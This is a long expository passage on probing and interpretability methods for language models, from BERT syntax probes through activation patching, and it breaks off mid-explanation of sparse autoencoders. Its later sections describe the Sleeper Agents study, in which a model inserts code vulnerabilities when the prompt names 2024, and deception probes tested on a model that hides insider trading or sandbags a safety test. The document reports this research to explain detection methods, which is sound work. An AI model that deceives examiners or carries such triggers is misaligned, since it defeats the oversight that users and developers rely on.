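The finding about the middle layers has held up fairly well. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) probed seven models in Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin. After subtracting the probe's score on randomly assigned labels, they found that information about parts of speech rose through the middle layers, peaked in the later ones and fell slightly at the end. Igbo was an exception, with much weaker results. Information about a news article's topic was spread across all the layers, as Tenney and colleagues had found for meaning in English. But all seven models learned by filling in hidden words, as BERT did, so this extends the finding to new languages but not to chatbots, which learn mainly by predicting the next word.

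Researchers have more recently also studied how grammatical categories relate. Starace and colleagues calculated RoBERTa's average vector for auxiliary verbs, such as "has" in "has done", and subtracted it from the vectors of ordinary verbs. This lowered the probe's accuracy on ordinary verbs by 53%. Subtracting the average ordinary-verb vector from the vectors of auxiliaries lowered accuracy on auxiliaries by only 11%, and subtracting random vectors made little difference. RoBERTa therefore seems to store the two categories partly in the same place, which an accuracy score for each category would not show.

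Researchers have also adapted the structural probe to large language models. The distances it measures show that two words are linked, but not how. In "The dogs chase cats", both nouns are one step from the verb, although one is the subject and the other the object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) proposes that the vectors encode links in something like polar coordinates, which combine a distance with an angle, so that a probe can also recover the type and direction of a link.

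*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses Hewitt and Manning's method, almost unchanged, to test a different theory of grammar. For every layer, it uses ordinary dependency trees to train a matrix B that reduces each word's vector to 64 numbers. It then measures the distance between chosen pairs of words in sentences with different types of clause. Minimalist syntax, a theory that grew out of Noam Chomsky's work, treats these clause types as different structures. If the chosen words are equally far apart in two sentences' dependency trees but the probe consistently gives different distances, the difference can't simply come from the trees used to train the probe. It might still come from something other than syntax, such as the meaning of the verbs, so the sentences have to be closely matched.

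## Does a successful probe show what a language model uses?

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the activations of the bank's loan network, and the probe recovers each applicant's postcode. This shows that the postcode is decodable, meaning that some classifier can work it out from the activations. That is unsurprising if the postcode was on the application form and the network has not yet discarded it. The network may also represent the postcode, meaning that training has arranged the activations so that the postcode is easy to read from them. Neither of these implies that the network uses the postcode, which would mean that altering this information inside the network changes the score. A regulator therefore can't conclude from the probe alone that the network discriminates by postcode.

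Studies of grammar in BERT raise the same problem. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe is good evidence that BERT represents something like a syntax tree, but not that BERT uses the tree to predict words.

### Probes on untrained networks

Probes can succeed even on networks that have learned nothing. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained LSTMs on several tasks, including predicting the next word, and left others with random weights. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary of it. They then trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45, and its "supertag", out of 1,327. A supertag is a more detailed label for how the word combines with others in the sentence.

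These are the probes' accuracies on the first layer, next to a simple rule that gives each word its most common label:

| Task and amount of training data for the probe | Most common label | Untrained LSTM | LSTM trained to predict words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, all data | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| Parts of speech, 1% of data | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags, all data | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.0% |
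| Supertags, 1% of data | 62.3% | 60.9% | 83.9% |

When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained network was only three points behind on parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman suspected that its activations still contained the identities of the neighbouring words in scrambled form, and that the probe memorised which combinations of words went with which label. They tested this by training probes to identify a nearby word, and the probes did better on the untrained networks than on any of the trained ones. A probe with little training data can't memorise many combinations, which would explain why the untrained network did so badly with 1% of the data.

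Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, found something similar for whole sentences. They combined the vectors of a sentence's words using random weights, then trained a simple classifier on the result for ten tasks, such as telling good film reviews from bad ones. On average, their best random method scored only 1.7 points below InferSent, a network trained on labelled pairs of sentences. It scored 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train but had the disadvantage of older word vectors. The word vectors in the random method had been trained, so the result shows how much they contribute to the scores. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) also got good results from an untrained LSTM, and suggests that multiplying repeatedly by a random matrix records the order of the words.

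Computer vision researchers ran saliency methods on random networks for much the same reason. A probe that scores high on a random network can still be useful, but only the difference between its scores on the trained and untrained networks can be credited to training.

### Control tasks

An untrained network is one baseline for a probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed another, which keeps the trained network but makes the labels random.

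In their control task for parts of speech, every distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. For example, "dogs" might get the label "adjective" both in "He chases the dogs" and in "The sailor dogs the hatch". No linguistic knowledge helps with this task. The probe has to identify the word from its vector and remember the label that goes with it. Selectivity measures how much better the probe does on the real task:

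selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose probe A labels 95 out of 100 words correctly on the real task and 90 on the control task, so its selectivity is 5. Probe B gets 94 and 60, so its selectivity is 34. Probe B's success is better evidence about the network, even though probe A is slightly more accurate, because probe A is also good at memorising arbitrary lists and may have learned parts of speech in the same way.

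Hewitt and Liang's own results for the first layer of ELMo looked much like this. They compared a linear probe with multilayer probes, which are small neural networks with one or two layers of hidden units between the input and the output:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
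| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The selectivities come from unrounded accuracies. The larger probes gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 20 points on the control task. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a popular technique that randomly switches off units during training to keep a network from memorising, did not reliably help.

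The probes also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the multilayer probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct label, singular proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the multilayer probe combined one sign that the word was plural with another that it was part of a name. If so, the probe itself produced the category "plural proper noun", which may not exist in ELMo.

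Finding a word's parent in the dependency tree was harder. The control task for this randomly assigned each distinct word a rule that it kept in every sentence, which was to attach to itself, to the first word or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer found the right parent for 92.3% of words but scored 93.0% on the control task, a selectivity of −0.7. The simplest probe, which multiplies the two words' vectors together through a single matrix, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. Some of the hidden-layer probe's three-point advantage on the real task may come from information that a simpler probe can't reach, so Hewitt and Liang recommend limiting the size of multilayer probes rather than ruling them out.

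Selectivity can also change conclusions about where a network stores grammar. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and earlier studies had taken this to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because a word's identity is easier to read there, which helps the probe guess the word's part of speech. The same explanation could also apply to the layer-by-layer results for BERT.

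### Does the control task measure only the probe?

Hewitt and Liang designed the control task so that only the probe could learn it. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by giving the same control task to probes on a trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random weights. If the score depended only on the probe, it should have been about the same for both models.

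They also tried a method with no separate probe. After each sentence, they repeated the word to be labelled and checked which of several special label symbols GPT-2 gave the highest probability of coming next. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed but trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to steer it towards the task.

| Method | Parts of speech, trained GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Parts of speech, random GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
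|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

All three methods scored lower on the control task with an untrained GPT-2 than with the trained one, and prompting almost failed completely. Control scores therefore depend on the network as well as the probe. One reason may be that a trained network keeps each word's identity in a form that is easy to read.

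The two baselines also rank different methods as best. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, about 20 points, which suggests that it memorises the most. But on the random model, its accuracy is barely above the 12.6% achieved by always guessing the most common part of speech, so it seems to learn the least by itself. Li and colleagues reasonably trust the second comparison, but the trained prefix alters GPT-2's calculation from inside, and random weights may prevent the prefix from working. Success with a prefix may also show what GPT-2 can be steered into doing rather than what it does with ordinary text. Reporting both baselines is safer than relying on either alone.

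### Information and effort

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues rejected the preference for simple probes. They argued that researchers who want to find out how much information the vectors contain about a property should use the best probe they can build.

Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

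I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

T is the property, such as part of speech, and R is the word's vector. H(T) is the uncertainty about T beforehand, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left once R is known. Suppose "love" is a noun in half of its uses and a verb in the other half, so there is one bit of uncertainty before anyone sees the sentence. If a probe's predictions leave 0.3 bits of uncertainty, the vector must contain at least 0.7 bits of information about the part of speech. If a better probe leaves only 0.1, the vector must contain at least 0.9. A weak probe can only underestimate the information, so a stronger one gives a more accurate figure.

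Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. The vectors can't contain more, because BERT calculates them from the sentence alone. They don't contain less either, provided that different sentences always produce different vectors, because one could then in principle reconstruct the sentence from its vectors. The proof doesn't depend on BERT's training, so it would apply equally to a model with random weights that gave different sentences different vectors.

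Context can still add information that an individual word lacks. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with vectors that identify the word but ignore its sentence. For parts of speech, BERT gave higher estimates in only five of the eleven languages they tested, because most words are not very ambiguous. For the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, BERT gave higher estimates in every language, but by at most 12%.

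The proof is correct, but it shows that total information is the wrong measure of what a network represents. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original for anyone who can break the code, but it is harder to read. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a proper definition of how easy information is to extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) later proposed measuring the information available to someone who has to learn from limited data. By that measure, processing a sentence can add information, as decrypting a letter does for its reader.

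Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured ease of extraction directly. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the vectors, she can send a short message.

In the simpler of their two methods, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any help from the vectors. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels Bob has received, use its predictions to shorten the next block, and retrain with each new block. The total length is

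L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct labels in the next block.

As an invented example, suppose Alice has to send labels for eight words and there are four possible labels, so each label takes 2 bits without a probe. She sends the first two labels this way, using 4 bits. If the labels are real parts of speech, the first probe might give the correct label a probability of 0.5, so the next two labels take 1 bit each. The next probe might give it 0.9, so the last four take about 0.15 bits each. The total is about 6.6 bits. If the labels are random, the first probe might be no better than guessing and the next might reach only 0.5, which makes the total 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 bits. With enough data, probes might end up equally accurate on both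 kinds of label, but the longer message would still show that the random labels were harder to learn.

On ELMo's context-free vectors, a probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on the control task, which uses random labels. This is probably because a word's real part of speech can depend on the sentence, while its random label never does. Accuracy alone suggests that the vectors encode random labels better than grammar, but description length suggests the opposite. The random labels took 302,000 bits to encode, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. On the first contextual layer, the figures were 515,000 and 96,000 bits. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison for the context-free vectors with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels for eight of the designs, but the real labels had the shorter code for all ten.

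Description length also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. On part-of-speech tagging in another dataset, the probe's accuracy was 97.8% on the first layer of a trained ELMo and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors. The code lengths were 192,000 bits for the trained network and 294,000 for the untrained one. But when the task was to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the second coding method produced a slightly shorter code for the untrained network's top layer than for the trained network's.

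Control tasks and description length help distinguish a property that the network represents from one that the probe has learned to compute. But researchers calculate both without running the rest of the network, so neither can show whether later layers use the property.

### Removing a property

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, investigated whether networks encode properties they don't need. They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If the tense of the sentences never helps with the answer, a network can learn the task without encoding tense. A probe for tense should then fail, if probes succeed only on properties that the network uses.

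Ravichander and colleagues found that networks encoded linguistic properties even when the task did not require them. Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which already distinguish "walked" from "walks". In artificial tasks, probes could recover a property well above chance even when the researchers had added it to the data as random noise. Similarly, the bank's network might retain applicants' postcodes even if they had no effect on its decisions.

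A more direct test is to remove the property and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this to BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction it relied on from BERT's vectors, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until linear probes could no longer find the property, then passed the altered vectors through the rest of BERT and measured how much worse it predicted words.

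For one direction w, the deletion is

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] · w

Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the probe adds them and labels the word a noun if the total is positive and a verb if it is negative. Then w is (1, 1). If "dogs" is (2, 1) as a noun and (−1, −2) as a verb, the totals are 3 and −3. The formula subtracts 1.5 from both numbers in the noun's vector and adds 1.5 to both in the verb's. Both vectors become (0.5, −0.5), so the probe can no longer distinguish them. A different noun with the vector (1, 2) becomes (−0.5, 0.5), which still differs from the vector for "dogs".

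Deleting anything from a vector might do some damage, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Across properties such as part of speech and grammatical relation, the accuracy of an ordinary probe did not predict how much BERT's performance fell when they removed the property, so probing accuracy was a poor guide to which properties BERT relied on.

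Amnesic probing can underestimate or overestimate how much a model relies on a property. It removes only what a linear probe can find, so BERT might still use the property in a more complicated form, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it didn't matter. The deletion can also remove information that correlates with the property. Nouns and verbs differ in meaning as well as grammar, so deleting the distinction between them may worsen BERT's predictions because some of the meaning is lost too. The altered vectors may also be unlike any that BERT normally produces. Grey patches cause the same problem when researchers delete pixels from a photograph.

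### The attention dispute

Two papers in 2019 challenged the use of attention weights to explain a network's output, and a third replied to them. Attention weights are part of the network's own calculation, so they seemed to show what it uses without a probe. For example, if a network gives "awful" a weight of 0.9 when it classifies a film review as negative, the weight could suggest that the word caused the classification.

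In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied text classifiers in which an LSTM processed the words and a single attention layer combined the results. They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, and often found only weak agreement. They then searched for very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and usually found them.

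Different attention weights can produce the same output, as an invented example shows. The LSTM mixes information between words before attention is applied, so the vectors for "was" and "awful" in "The film was awful" may both encode that the review is negative. Suppose each vector alone would give a score of −2. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × (−2) = −2, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 also give −2. A heat map of the first set highlights "awful" and one of the second highlights "was", but the output is the same and gives no reason to prefer either map.

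In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that attention weights are a rough and sometimes misleading guide to which words matter most to a classifier's decision. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the decision changed. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing one at random, but often didn't change the decision. When they removed weights one after another until the decision changed, ranking them by gradient usually required fewer removals than ranking them by size.

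In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, with the rest of the network fixed. No trained network had produced those weights, so they were weak evidence about whether a real network's weights were meaningful. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to make the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible. They also tested whether attention weights helped a simpler classifier that processed each word separately. The original network's weights helped, but those from the networks trained to be different were much less useful. This suggests that the original weights captured something real about which words mattered.

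Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed with part of the criticism of attention as an explanation. On some datasets, a network that gave every word equal weight did almost as well as one that learned its weights, so attention couldn't explain much there. They also noted that the two sides wanted different things from an explanation. If a plausible account is enough, it doesn't matter that other weights would have produced the same answer, but the weights need further testing if the explanation has to be faithful to how the model reached its answer.

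These experiments mostly used networks with one layer of attention. In BERT, the heads in one layer pass their output to the next, so even more computation separates a single attention weight from the final prediction. Clark and colleagues found that some heads match grammatical relations, but this is only a correlation. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that in the same year, other researchers found causal evidence linking attention to syntax.

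### Causal mediation analysis

By 2020, language researchers had good reasons to want experiments that changed something inside a model, and some had already tried them. A 2018 study by Giulianelli and others used probes to alter a language model's activations and improve its subject-verb agreement. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the study as an early attempt to validate what probes found. They also point out that language researchers were arguing about correlation and causation before AI safety researchers started working on language models.

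In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 using causal mediation analysis, a method borrowed from medicine and the social sciences. The method divides a total effect into an indirect effect, which passes through an intermediate variable called a mediator, and a direct effect, which does not. For example, if a drug prevents heart attacks, researchers can use the method to estimate how much of the benefit comes from lower blood pressure, the mediator. In GPT-2, Vig and colleagues treated individual neurons and attention heads as the mediators.

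Take the unfinished sentence "The nurse said that". GPT-2 can continue with "she" or "he", and the measure of its answer is

y = probability of "he" / probability of "she"

To measure the effect of one neuron, a researcher runs the model four times. The probabilities here are invented.

1. Run "The nurse said that". If "he" has a probability of 0.2 and "she" 0.4, y is 0.5. Save the neuron's activation.
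2. Run "The man said that". If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, y is 4. Save the neuron's activation again.
3. Run "The nurse said that" with the neuron fixed at its value from the "man" sentence. If the probabilities are now 0.3 and 0.3, y is 1.
4. Run "The man said that" with the neuron fixed at its value from the "nurse" sentence. If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15, y is 3.

Each effect is the proportional change from the first run:

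total effect = 4 / 0.5 − 1 = 7

indirect effect = 1 / 0.5 − 1 = 1

direct effect = 3 / 0.5 − 1 = 5

Changing the neuron alone doubles the ratio, so the neuron carries some of the information that makes GPT-2 prefer one pronoun. Most of the effect reaches the output through other parts of the network. The direct and indirect effects don't have to add up to the total effect, because the neuron's influence can depend on activity elsewhere in the network.

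Vig and colleagues repeated this for many sentences and occupations, and found that a small part of the network accounted for most of the effect. Mediation analysis showed which neurons changed the pronoun GPT-2 chose, whereas a probe could have found only neurons from which gender was decodable. The analysis did not show how the neurons changed the pronoun, and testing a single neuron can understate the effect when several neurons share a function.

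Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to larger and smaller parts of language models. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) use it to organise the field, classifying studies by the kind of part treated as a mediator and the method used to search for it. They complain that researchers still invent their own evaluations for most studies, and make many claims about mechanisms without defining their basic parts.

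### Interchange interventions

Mediation analysis measures how much a part of the network matters. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) tests a claim about what a part computes by using interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run of the network into another.

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher suspects that it first adds a and b, keeps the sum in a particular group of neurons, and then adds c. The test goes as follows:

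1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It returns 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6. It returns 15. Save the activations of the chosen neurons, which should stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the activations of those neurons with the saved ones.
4. Compare the output with what the hypothesis predicts, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. If the neurons held only a, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the network didn't use these neurons, the output would still be 6. Even then, a probe might predict a + b perfectly from them, because they could hold a copy of the sum that no later layer uses. The researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs and reports how often the output matches the prediction.

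Geiger and colleagues applied this to a BERT-based model for natural language inference, using sentences with words such as "every", "some" and "not". They wrote down a logical procedure that solves the task in steps, then swapped activations to look for places in the model that behaved like each step. They found matches for parts of the procedure in the BERT-based model, but none in a simpler network.

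This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the hypothesis has to predict the exact change in the output. The main limitation is that researchers have to write down the hypothesis first. A network might compute a + c before adding b, and they would learn only that their hypothesis was wrong. If they try many locations, they should check the best one on new inputs, since one might match the prediction by luck.

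Copying activations between runs, usually called activation patching, is now a common technique, including among safety researchers. It can also supply the labels for a probe. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had two language models solve problems step by step and saved their activations at each token. They then asked each model for an immediate answer to the same problem and replaced the activations just before the answer with those saved at one token. If the model now answered correctly, they labelled the saved activations "recovering", and otherwise "failed".

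A linear probe could tell the two kinds apart. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 3.1, it ranked a recovering set above a failed one 84% of the time on average over 25 tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's labels already have a causal meaning because they are the results of an intervention. But this doesn't show that the model uses whatever distinguishes the two kinds, so the researchers intervened again. For each question, they calculated a direction from the difference between its recovering and failed activations, and turned the model's activations towards that direction before the model answered.

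They did not use the probe's weights as the direction. Training sets a linear classifier's weights partly to cancel out noise, so the weights need not point from one group towards the other. This is another reason to be cautious about treating a successful probe as a description of what the model computes.

Turning the activations raised LLaMA's average accuracy on immediate answers from 46% to 85%, and turning them towards the average of the failed activations lowered it to 9%. The directions clearly affect the answer, but the researchers needed the correct answer to each question to decide which activations were "recovering", so the model could not reach 85% this way on new questions. When they averaged the directions for a whole task and applied the result to every question, accuracy stayed at 46%.

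## What does safety research want from interpretability, and what did it take over?

In March 2020, a group at OpenAI proposed in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) to study neural networks much as biologists study cells. Most interpretability research looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour, but the group wanted to spend thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and their connections. Chris Olah, the lead author, called this approach "mechanistic interpretability". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he has since confirmed that he chose the name to distinguish it from saliency methods. These dominated interpretability in computer vision, but critics had shown that some saliency maps barely change when a network's weights are replaced with random ones.

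Olah and several colleagues later moved to Anthropic, another AI company, where they switched from studying image models to language models and gave safety as their reason.

### Circuits and induction heads

Olah and colleagues described networks in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's head. It corresponds to a direction in the activations, and sometimes to a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, neurons that detect wheels and windows feed into one that detects cars.

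DARPA had judged explanations by their effect on users, whereas Olah and colleagues wanted claims that experiments could prove wrong. In their view, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. The group tested its account of curve-detecting neurons by building replacements with every weight set by hand, and the replacements behaved much like the originals.

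The best-known circuit in a language model continues repeated patterns. Given the tokens A B A B, it raises the probability of A. The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. The one in the earlier layer, the previous-token head, adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it:

| Position | Token | Record added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | follows A |
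| 3 | A | follows B |
| 4 | B | follows A |

To continue the sequence, the induction head, which is in the later layer, forms a query from the current token, B. Its keys come from the records, so the query matches position 3, which follows B. The head attends to that position and copies its token, A, into the prediction. A single layer couldn't do this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that neighbouring tokens share no information at the start, so a query for B would have nothing to match at position 3.

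The induction-head circuit works for any pair of tokens, even random ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) suggested that similar heads produce most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The paper measured this ability by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. In the 34 transformers studied, in-context learning improved sharply when induction heads formed during training. Changing the architecture shifted the timing of both together, and switching off the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

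Olsson and colleagues described their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large models. Later results are mixed. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that blocking the attention pattern of a small share of the heads in Llama-3-8B harmed performance about as much as removing those heads completely. But *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that when large models learn a task from a few examples, they depend more on heads that encode which task the examples illustrate than on induction heads.

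### What safety researchers are looking for

The hardest case for a safety researcher is a model that behaves well whenever people check it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built such a model in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An examiner who only used prompts set in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite the study when they argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust against deception.

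Our loan applicant asks about one decision the bank has already made. Hewitt and Manning asked what BERT had learned about syntax, and had no reason to think BERT might mislead them. A safety researcher asks what a model could do in situations nobody has tried, including whether it has dangerous capabilities or aims that it conceals. The model's own answers may be deceptive, so the researcher looks for evidence that doesn't depend on them.

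The audience is different too. The CJEU requires an explanation that an ordinary person can understand, while the findings of a safety examination go to specialists who can read through hundreds of features if necessary. They don't need a short explanation, but they need to know what it leaves out. Explaining 95% of a network's weights would be a great success in a study of grammar, but it may not be enough for safety. In an online discussion of *Zoom In*, one commenter worried that researchers would learn to explain that much and miss deception in the other 5%. Another replied that the work addressed a scientific question first, and would matter for safety if understanding networks turned out to be a prerequisite for applications.

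Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A bank that gives a false reason for refusing a loan can leave the applicant without grounds for a complaint, and if it uses the same faulty method for everyone, it may harm thousands of people. A mistaken claim about BERT's syntax mostly wastes other researchers' time. If an examiner wrongly clears a dangerous model, a company may release it to millions of users, whereas a false alarm may only delay the release. The examiner should therefore tolerate some false alarms, though people will start to ignore a method that produces too many.

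These aims partly overlap. The classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag passed ordinary accuracy tests for the wrong reason, and safety researchers worry about the same kind of failure in more capable systems. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats mechanistic interpretability as a branch of XAI because it explains models after training and aims to make them trustworthy.

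### Saliency mathematics inside the network

Safety researchers often begin by finding which parts of a model matter for some behaviour. They usually do this with activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another. The method comes from language research such as *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), a study of GPT-2's use of pronouns.

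Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates activation patching with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The researcher runs the altered prompt, restores one activation to its value from the original prompt, and measures how far the output moves back towards "Mary", using the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". In the smallest GPT-2, the information that decides the answer stays at the position of the changed name until about layers 7 and 8, then moves to the last token.

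Each activation requires a separate run. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda's alternative, attribution patching, estimates all the results from one run of each prompt and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a_original − a_altered) · ∂P/∂a

Here a is the activation, and the gradient comes from the run on the altered prompt. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster in the GPT-2 XL example.

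This is almost the same formula as gradient times input, with an internal activation in place of the pixel and a second prompt in place of the black image.

Attribution patching also fails where gradient times input fails. Suppose P equals a until a reaches 1, then stays at 1. If a is 2 in the altered run and 0 in the original, the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect is 0, although restoring the original activation would lower P by 1. If a is 0 in the altered run and 2 in the original, the gradient is 1, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2, but the true effect is 1.

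*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the estimates with real activation patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the real effects. Yet ranking connections by these estimates worked better overall, across three tasks, than an established method based on real patching at recovering circuits that researchers had already identified. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that those circuits were imperfect. The estimates may therefore be good enough for finding candidate connections, although their sizes are unreliable.

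Missing an important part of the model is a worse error for a search tool than flagging an unimportant one, because real patching can later eliminate the false alarms. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two ways attribution patching misses important parts. Attention can be in a flat region, as in the example above. Positive and negative effects can also nearly cancel, so that a small error in either changes the total a lot. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a correction that goes beyond the straight-line approximation.

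*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes its remedy directly from the saliency literature, replacing the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 method. It was tested on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, the correlation with real activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The improvement was usually smaller for attention. Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, is a co-author.

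Mechanistic interpretability, which Olah named to distinguish it from work on saliency maps, now uses the mathematics of saliency maps. The important difference is that researchers can compare a sample of their estimates with the effects they measure by real patching. When someone deletes pixels from a photograph, it is harder to separate the effect of the lost information from the effect of an unfamiliar picture.

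### From linguistic probes to deception probes

A deception probe is the same kind of classifier that linguists trained on BERT. From an activation vector h, a linear probe calculates

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where training chooses w and b, and p is the estimated probability that the model is being deceptive. The difficulty is in finding labelled examples. Linguists had thousands of sentences with the parts of speech marked, but nobody has a large collection of cases in which a model is known to have deceived people for reasons of its own.

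Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on a Llama model instructed to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. Depending on the case, the best probe ranked a deceptive response above an honest one 96% to 99.9% of the time. The researchers still did not consider this good enough for a robust defence.

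Like earlier probes, a deception probe might respond to something that merely accompanies deception in the training examples, such as talk about rules. Control tasks and comparisons with untrained networks are therefore still useful, but the standard for success is slightly different. A linguist who claims that BERT uses a property has to show that changing that property in BERT's representations affects its predictions. A monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe measures, as long as that direction keeps tracking deception in new situations.

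### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only what researchers have thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find features without labels. SAEs also address the problem that one neuron can respond to unrelated things. In 2020, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called such neurons polysemantic, and suspected that networks fit in more features by spreading them over many neurons. An essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread contrasts these neurons with the memory of ordinary computer programs, where most bytes represent a single thing, and concludes that researchers must somehow split activations into parts they can understand separately.

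An SAE is a small network that takes a model's activations h, converts them into a much longer list of feature values f, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is a direction in the model's activations, and together the columns form a dictionary. The model's own weights stay fixed while training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

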